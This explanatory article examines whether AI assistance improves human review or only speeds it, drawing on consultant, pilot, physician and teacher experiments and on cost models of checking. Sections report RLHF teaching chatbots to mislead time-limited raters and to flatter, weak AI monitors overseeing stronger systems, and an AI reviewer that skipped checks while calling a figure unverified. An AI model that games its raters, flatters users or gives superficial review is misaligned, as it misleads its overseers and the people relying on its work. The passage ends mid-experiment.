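# AI that improves human decisions and AI that only makes them faster

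## What AI help can change in a decision

Much professional work involves judging what someone else produced, such as a manuscript or a loan application. Increasingly, an AI system wrote the material or advises the person judging it. That help can make the judgment more accurate. It can also let the person get through more cases in a day while looking less closely at each one. Observers can easily confuse the two because they see the time saved immediately but may discover missed mistakes much later, if at all.

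### An experiment with consultants

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, produced both outcomes with the same AI model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on 758 of the firm's consultants, who each did a first task unaided as a baseline. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of three groups: no AI, access to GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 plus videos and notes on how to prompt it well.

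The main task for 373 of the participants was a business case in which they had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most room to grow. They worked from a spreadsheet and a set of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 came to the wrong conclusion even when given both, and the researchers had chosen the case for that reason.

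| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guide | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across both AI groups, consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without AI, and they finished sooner. The firm tied recognition, which affected bonuses, to how well they did, and its appraisals don't consider how long people take within the deadline. The AI group given a prompting guide was the least accurate, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

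The last column of the table shows how graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness. They scored the AI-assisted ones higher, even among the recommendations that were wrong. A partner who read only the finished memo would have had less reason to doubt a wrong recommendation written with AI than one the consultant had written alone.

The other 385 consultants were given an 18-step task that GPT-4 handled well, inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster, and earned quality scores roughly 30% higher. The same tool had hurt the other group's work, and the consultants had no reliable way of telling beforehand which kind of task they were facing.

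The business case is a single task, and the researchers looked for one the model would get wrong. Co-author Ethan Mollick recalls in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, that finding it "wasn't easy". The experiment shows what can happen when the AI is wrong, but doesn't measure how often that happens. The model was the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind what consultants use now. A current system may well get the brand question right, but the same danger would remain on harder questions.

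A reviewer is the person who must approve, correct or reject a piece of work or a case, such as a consultant deciding whether to adopt GPT-4's answer. Throughput is the number of cases decided in a given time. Scrutiny is the checking a reviewer does before deciding, such as reading, testing or comparing with sources. An escaped error is a mistake that remains in the work after review (software engineers often write "escaped defect"). On the business case, AI raised throughput, but the share of recommendations with an escaped error rose from 15.5% without AI to 29.4% with GPT-4 and 40% with GPT-4 and the guide.

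### Four possible results

Since time and errors can each move in either direction, adding AI help to a decision can end in four ways.

- Faster and better: a spell-checker underlines a typo that the writer would have needed a second read to find, and might have missed.
- Faster and worse: a shopper accepts a grocery app's suggested substitutes with one tap, and a sauce with peanuts arrives for a child who cannot eat them.
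- Slower and better: a pharmacy computer warns that two medicines interact, and the pharmacist rings the doctor before handing over the box.
- Slower and worse: a traveller spends half an hour rewording requests to a booking assistant and ends up with a worse connection than the one on the printed timetable.

Timing can show only whether AI makes work faster or slower. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, timed experienced open-source programmers with and without early-2025 AI tools and found that the tools made them 19% slower. Lijo (2026) re-analysed the same 246 programming jobs in *Counting the Bandages* and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. Judging whether the tools made the work better or worse would require examining the code.

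Lijo uses two imaginary analysts to show how AI can make a decision faster without improving it. Each has to produce a page of figures from three companies' filings, which would take an hour and a half without help, and both get the same AI draft. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst did far better on time, but saved the extra 28 minutes by leaving two wrong figures in the brief, which someone else will have to deal with later.

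Telling which analysts are more accurate requires knowing the correct figures. The researchers at Boston Consulting Group knew them because they had built the case themselves. An ordinary office does not, which is why it needs the brief. It can therefore mistake faster but worse work for an improvement for a long time, and a tool that makes work slower but better may look like a failed purchase. When greater accuracy takes more time, someone has to decide how many minutes an avoided error is worth, which requires measuring both time and errors.

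### Information, attention and effort

AI help can change what a reviewer knows, where the reviewer looks, and how hard the reviewer checks. A search tool that puts the relevant clause of a lease beside a claim about the lease adds information. Software that highlights an odd payment in a bank statement draws attention to that line and away from the others. A finished draft with a confident verdict at the top discourages checking, because it makes opening the sources feel less necessary.

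AI help can give people bad information, misdirect their attention or reduce their effort, and the loss of effort is the hardest to detect afterwards. If the AI cites the wrong clause, a colleague can look it up, and an auditor can compare the lines it highlighted with the places where errors later turned up. Missing effort leaves almost no trace, because an approval looks the same on record whether the reviewer read for ten minutes or ten seconds. An employer can log how long each file stayed open, but that doesn't show whether anyone read it. Employers also usually buy the tool to shorten those times, so they count the drop in effort as the benefit.

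Reviewers may not notice that they have stopped looking for errors, because finding none feels like evidence that the tool is reliable. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the wider tendency, which long predates chatbots, to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

The experiment cannot establish whether the consultants checked less. GPT-4 gave them bad information in the form of a wrong answer, and it also drafted text for them, so some of the time they saved was typing time. Lijo adds that consultants would have been quick and often wrong if they trusted the model too much, but also if they judged its reliability correctly and felt that a mistake in an exercise did not matter much. The published data fit both explanations. Choosing between them would require an experiment that varied the stakes or in which people were told the model's true error rate.

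Lijo ran a similar experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and Lijo varied what its instructions said about the drafting model's error rate. When the instructions understated that rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was true. Only the reviewer's information about reliability had changed, so the whole loss came from reduced effort. The experiment used one AI model, with the costs of checking and of errors stated in its prompt, and is not direct evidence about people. It does show that reduced effort alone can make decisions faster and worse.

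### What a careless rating teaches a model

In the cases so far, a careless approval affects only one brief or memo, but the damage spreads much further when the approval becomes training material.

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to a request, and human raters mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers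 want correct answers, but training raises the score, which imitates the ratings of people with limited time, including the weaknesses in those ratings.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of reward models, which tend to favour long answers. This may be partly because informative answers are often longer, but tired or unmotivated raters may also use the rule of thumb that longer is better.

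A little arithmetic shows how such a habit gets into the model. The usual formula for learning from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward the system is trying to learn. Suppose raters who are not really reading pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. The reward model that fits this best gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, for nothing but length. The last training step can then enlarge the bias. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, and with a penalty weight of β the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.85/β). With β at 0.5, a chatbot that began by giving the longer answer half the time ends up giving it about 84% of the time. The raters' lean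 was 70%.

The same reasoning applies to flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how raters' preference for agreeable answers passes into the reward model and then into the chatbot. Roughly, training makes the chatbot agree with users more if, among the answers it already tends to give, those that agree earn higher rewards from that model on average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the argument from the content of an answer to the rater's state, and proposes an audit to detect this bias in the ratings.

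How much this matters in practice is less certain. Wen and colleagues tried to measure it by training small models and giving people three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, or ten to judge a computer program. After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. For a while this was the standard demonstration that RLHF teaches models to mislead. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the stories.

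They repaired one of the set-ups by using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that this experiment shows how strong the effect is.

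That criticism seems right, and the 2024 percentages should not carry much weight. The repaired experiment is still relevant, because a reward model that cannot see the story is in the same position as a rater who has not read it. The chatbot learned almost nothing about being correct from that model's feedback, but it learned a good deal from the feedback of a judge with access to the story.

### Scalable oversight, or amplified oversight

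The trouble gets worse as AI output gets harder to judge. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to rate one. But if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly decide whether it really is a flaw. Critiques like this and debate between two AI systems are both examples of scalable oversight, the common name for methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge reliably unaided.

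Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight". In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe the aim as supervising any single situation about as well as a human who completely understood why the AI produced its output. They say this need not include covering large numbers of situations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also give this reason for the term in a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity*, since "scalable" may also refer to spreading oversight across many inputs.

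The consultants' problem recurs with the word "scalable", which can mean better judgment on each case or more cases judged. A method can deliver the second without the first. The DeepMind team's description has since become plainer. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write of enabling "weak overseers to provide good incentives to strong AI systems during training", which describes the quality of the judgment and doesn't mention volume.

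No company can afford careful human judgment of everything its models do. Shah and colleagues treat high-volume review as a separate job and give it to cheaper AI judges, which can look at vastly more inputs. They acknowledge that these judges will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they stand in for, and typically weaker than the systems they monitor.

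## Measuring time saved and errors missed together

A cheap AI judge that misses some errors, or a tool that makes people faster but less careful, can still be worth using, depending on how much time it saves, how many more errors get through and what those errors cost. Lijo proposes measuring time and errors together, then calculating how much an error would have to cost before the tool was no longer worth using.

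### Time saved, extra errors and the break-even cost

Suppose two randomly chosen groups do the same kind of work, one with an AI tool and one without. The clock runs from when a worker receives the task to when the worker hands over the result. The share of time saved is

τ = 1 − (average time with AI) / (average time without AI).

An auditor then examines the finished work of both groups without knowing which group produced it. The change in the rate of escaped errors is

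δ = (share of AI-assisted results with an error) − (share of unassisted results with an error).

An error is anything the person who asked for the work would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. If δ is negative, the tool has helped workers avoid errors.

The audit has to cover both groups because people working without AI also make mistakes. A firm that audits only its AI-assisted work cannot tell whether those errors would have happened anyway. An audit that overlooks the same share of errors in both groups will understate the difference between them, but cannot show a difference where none exists. Easier measures, such as how often a software team reverts a change, miss every error that nobody notices.

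Workers' estimates of how much time they saved can't replace timing the work. METR's programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Participants often used AI when it was the less efficient choice, and overestimated the time and effort it saved them.

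Measurements of time saved also have to include the time spent checking the AI's work. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark "roughly 100x faster" than experts. That figure counts only the model's running time. The experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to write one. Lijo points out that an expert who reviews every draft could therefore work at most 3.6 times faster, even if all the drafts were perfect.

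The ratio of average times gives long tasks more weight. In one of Lijo's examples, a tool makes the typical task 10.5% slower but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it saves the most time on the longest tasks. An employer who pays by the hour would want to know the change in total hours. Neither figure measures how often the tool helps, since each worker does a given task only once, with the tool or without it. METR's data are consistent with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the programming tasks.

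To weigh the time saved against the extra errors, take a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it pays only if each extra error costs less than 600 minutes to deal with later. In general,

break-even cost of an error = (minutes saved per task) / δ,

which here is 18 / 0.03 = 600. For a tool that makes work slower but more accurate, the reading flips, and the tool pays if an error costs more than the break-even figure. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price.

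Lijo does not assign a fixed value to an error, because errors vary as widely as a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide. Readers can instead compare the break-even time with the stakes in their own work. In the business case at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes. The ratio is less useful when a few errors do far more harm than the rest, because the average harm then depends on disasters too rare to show up in an ordinary audit.

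### How long a reviewer should check

Lijo also offers a model of how long a sensible reviewer would check an AI draft. It uses five quantities:

- q is the probability that the draft contains an error.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error if there is one.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once found.
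- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them. It is larger than R.

If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in V minutes of checking is 1 − exp(−V/κ). The formula comes from the theory of searching for ships and aircraft. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it by cutting a search into many short pieces, each with the same small chance of finding the missing object. For a draft, the chance that all n pieces miss the error is (1 − V/(nκ))^n, which approaches exp(−V/κ) as the pieces get smaller. If κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%.

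A reader who works through a document methodically and catches every error in the lines they read would find more errors than the formula predicts. The Coast Guard manual treats the formula as a lower limit for organised searches, but adds that wind, drift and distraction bring real searches closer to that limit. Fatigue may have a similar effect on methodical reading.

Once the draft exists, the expected total cost in minutes is the checking time, plus the cost of repairing an error if the reviewer finds it, plus the later cost if the reviewer does not:

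total = V + q × [(1 − exp(−V/κ)) × R + exp(−V/κ) × c].

Another minute of checking always costs one minute. What it brings in is the chance of finding an error during that minute, which is q × exp(−V/κ) / κ, multiplied by the c − R minutes that finding it saves. The reviewer should stop when the gain has fallen to one minute. Setting the two equal and solving for V gives

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

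V* is the best amount of time to spend checking. When the AI's error rate is below q† (read "q-dagger"), checking is not worthwhile and V* is zero.

At V*, the share of drafts that still contain an error is q × exp(−V*/κ), which equals q†. So as long as the AI is bad enough to need checking, this share doesn't depend on how bad it is. Within that range, a better AI reduces the time the reviewer spends checking but not the share of drafts left with an error.

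Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and an escaped error loses 600 minutes. Then q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should check each draft for 12.3 minutes and will miss an error in 0.85% of them. Halving the AI's error rate to 5% cuts the checking time to 8.9 minutes but leaves escaped errors at 0.85%. Halving the time it takes to find an error, for instance by linking each figure to its source, cuts the checking time to 7.9 minutes and escaped errors to 0.42%. In this model, making AI output easier to check improves quality, but making the AI more accurate does not until it is accurate enough to go unchecked.

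*Queue & AI* (2026) derives the same logarithmic rule from a model of work waiting in a queue. Because that model assumes the same exponential curve, the agreement supports the algebra more than the psychology.

### What it costs to trust the AI too much

The formula uses the reviewer's belief about the AI's error rate, and that belief may be wrong. If the AI still errs in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes it errs in 1%, the reviewer checks for 5 × ln(1/0.85), or about 0.8 minutes.

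| Per draft, with a true error rate of 10% | Reviewer believes 10% | Reviewer believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.34 min | 0.83 min |
| Expected repairs | 0.92 min | 0.15 min |
| Time on the clock | 13.26 min | 0.98 min |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Expected later cost | 5.08 min | 50.85 min |
| Total | 18.34 min | 51.83 min |

The over-trusting reviewer finishes each draft 12 minutes sooner than the other reviewer. Once missed errors are counted, the net result is 33.5 minutes worse per draft, because ten times as many get through and each wastes ten hours. Lijo's general formula for this net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate. The formula holds if both reviewers do some checking.

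Trusting the AI too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. In this example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft, because extra checking takes minutes while a missed error wastes hours.

A reviewer can also check too little despite knowing the AI's true error rate. The model includes every minute lost to an escaped error, but other people lose much of that time. If the reviewer expects to lose only 60 of the 600 minutes, their personal threshold for checking rises to 5/50, or 10%, and their best choice is not to check at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes the rational response even for someone who means to be careful.

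### What depends on the assumptions

The exact results assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that the search for it follows the exponential curve, and that a repair leaves nothing wrong. They also assume that the reviewer never mistakes sound work for an error, decides beforehand how long to check, and minimises the total cost, including the part that falls on others.

Search theorists have long known that the curve doesn't suit every search. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called it fairly realistic in many military uses but found definite drawbacks in others. When Lijo tried differently shaped curves, the logarithmic rule failed and the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant. That share also changes slightly if the reviewer stops at the first error found. In the worked example, 0.84% of drafts then go out with an error when the AI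 errs 2% of the time, and 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time, so slightly more faulty drafts get through with the better AI.

The result about over-trust is more general, because its direction doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. A reviewer who weighs time against missed errors in this way has less reason to check when they believe errors are rarer, so over-trust can never make the work slower or reduce the number of errors missed. The size of the loss does depend on the curve, so the figure of 33.5 minutes applies only to this example.

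Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, in the experiment with briefs of nine company figures. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup of a figure as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if the drafting model erred in more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose with it, as the model predicts. Individual reviews departed from the model's smooth curve, however, because in 96% of them the reviewer looked up either none of the figures or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At rates of 10% and above, it checked every figure in every review.

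The prediction about over-trust held. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, the AI reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and let through errors expected to take up 135 minutes later. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. In another version, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafting model's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

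The experiment had no human reviewers. It could not test whether the share of missed errors stays constant, because nine lookups covered the whole brief and found every error. A reviewer of a long report never checks all of it.

### Skill and willingness to approve

The reviewer in Lijo's model never rejects sound work, but real reviewers do. A reviewer can catch every flaw by rejecting everything, so catching flaws does not by itself show skill. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell flawed work from sound work and how willing they are to approve work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI output.

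The theory supposes that each piece of work strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Flawed work looks more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes some threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed work the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound work the reviewer flags by mistake. Skill, or sensitivity, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

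where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The threshold, or criterion, is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. A higher criterion means that the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging anything, and so approves more readily.

Consider two reviewers who each judge 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are flawed.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
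|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught (H) | 80% | 65% |
| False alarms (F) | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion | 0 | 0.45 |
| Flawed drafts approved | 20 | 35 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Drafts approved | 74% | 84.5% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 87.5% |

The two reviewers are almost equally skilled. The lenient reviewer makes more correct decisions because most drafts are sound, but approves 75% more flawed drafts. Someone who approved all 1,000 drafts without opening them would be right 90% of the time. The strict reviewer catches 15 more flawed drafts but also rejects 90 more sound ones, so strictness is better if missing a flaw does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a sound draft.

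An AI tool that moves people from one column to the other hasn't improved their judgment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a shift of this kind among 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who simply received an AI recommendation decided fastest, in 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 seconds for those whose tool let them explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI before saying a theme was present. Measuring only time and accuracy would not have revealed this change. However, the participants were looking for a theme rather than for mistakes by the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that they approved more bad output.

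The threshold also moves when errors become rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched for targets such as weapons in baggage scans or signs of disease in medical images. When targets were rarer, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets barely changed. In some experiments the share of targets they missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The average shift may be too large, since small studies reported the biggest shifts, and searching an image is not the same as reading a draft. But if reviewers of AI drafts behave the same way, they would miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the AI became more reliable, even if they checked for just as long, and Lijo's detection curve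 does not account for this.

### Approval, agreement and confidence

Many organisations already record how often reviewers approve AI output. The approval rate can rise because the AI has improved or because reviewers have become more lenient, and organisations cannot tell which from the rate alone.

The rate of agreement with the AI has the same weakness. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right in two cases out of three, advising someone who follows it in two cases out of three. At that same rate of agreement, every yes-or-no decision is correct if the person overrides the AI only when it is wrong, but just one in three is correct if the person overrides it only when it is right.

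*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss from relying on AI badly into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. It compares real participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the best cases. In an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, people followed the AI too often, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The ideal decision-maker benefits from hindsight, which widens the gap, but the conclusion held under a more cautious calculation. Making those participants more sceptical in general would not have addressed the main problem.

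More agreement with the AI is not always a bad sign either. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept advice improves decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person and can make them worse if the AI is less accurate.

Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes people answering difficult questions in three stages. Alone, they got 37.0% right. Seeing the AI's prediction raised that to 49.8%, while their average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing an explanation of the prediction then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy. In a satisfaction survey, they would have rated the explanation higher, although only the prediction made them more accurate.

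### How many clean audits justify not checking

All of these problems call for auditing finished work against the truth, and the audits need to be large. Suppose 3% of unassisted results contain an error and an employer wants to know whether AI has raised that to 6%. By the standard formula, the employer would need to audit about 750 assisted and 750 unassisted results to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A trial with 50 of each could easily find no significant difference in quality even if the error rate had doubled.

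To justify skipping checks entirely, an employer needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below q†. If the true rate is q, the chance that k independent audits all come back clean is (1 − q)^k. When that chance falls below 5%, the employer can rule out an error rate of q or higher with 95% confidence. This takes roughly 3/q clean audits, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 clean audits support a claim that the error rate is below about 3%. In the worked example, where q† is 0.85%, the employer needs 352 clean audits. If one audited draft is faulty, the employer needs about 560 audits in total.

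Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for drugs with no recorded side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Thoroughness matters for audits of drafts too. If the auditor finds only half the errors, roughly 700 clean audits are needed instead of 352. The audits also have to cover the kind of work the AI will be doing, and they have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

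In Lijo's experiment, the only errors in the drafting model's 140 briefs were the ones Lijo planted. Treating the briefs as independent puts the model's own error rate below 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which checking became worthwhile. About 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to justify no longer checking. With the worked example's threshold of 0.85%, even 140 would have been too few.

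## Why reviewers accept wrong advice

In Lijo's model, a reviewer checks too little because they think errors are rare or because other people bear the consequences of a missed one. Experiments suggest there are other reasons too. Some participants have followed wrong advice from a machine they knew to be fallible, even though the right answer was visible on the same screen.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong machine advice, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's bad correction. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer misses "form" typed in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it.

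### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail. Each of 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students had the aid, which announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

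The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events it did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

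Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the disparity should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where it worked and losing about six where it failed. By the break-even reasoning used for time and errors, the aid was worth having unless the errors it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. They might be that harmful in a real cockpit if the faults the aid misses are the unusual ones.

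A student who did exactly what the aid recommended would have scored 88. The students scored 88.7, so their judgment added less than one point. They corrected nearly half of the aid's 12 failures but got about five of the other 88 events wrong despite correct advice.

They underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Over-trust of the kind in Lijo's model therefore cannot explain their mistakes.

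### Looking less once an answer is on screen

Skitka distinguishes two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. Putting the evidence where reviewers will see it helps only in the first case.

People's own accounts do not reliably show whether they checked something. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked a document may be mistaken in the same way.

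Omission errors seem harder to prevent than commission errors. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews made just as many errors of each kind. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One likely reason is that wrong advice gives a person something specific to check, while catching a problem the machine hasn't flagged requires them to keep looking without a prompt.

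Training did not protect doctors from flawed chatbot advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), conventional references, or both. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

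Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If that whole drop came from the three altered cases, diagnostic accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

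The trial had no group without AI advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a study that did measure accuracy without AI advice and suggests that the harm is real. In simulated diagnoses by 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

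### Anchoring on the suggested answer

Even a reviewer who can see all the evidence may stay too close to a suggestion. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first number or verdict they see and adjust it too little.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of its five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was three points too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI system.

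When the suggestion was harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was lenient, the distance was between 1.8 and 1.9 points with either label, and the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

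The suggestion itself seems to have mattered more than its source. Teachers only had to count the correct answers, yet their marks still differed from the fair mark by roughly half of the suggestion's error or more. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of that difference may come from teachers who mark differently anyway.

It is unclear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence. The paper's evidence for this is inconsistent. It reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human marker, but its statistical explanation of the effect relies on their rating it as more able. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

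Anchoring cannot explain errors by people who reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change it. The other half saw the recommendation before hearing the sound.

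The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice worse in steps. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also did not match the recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

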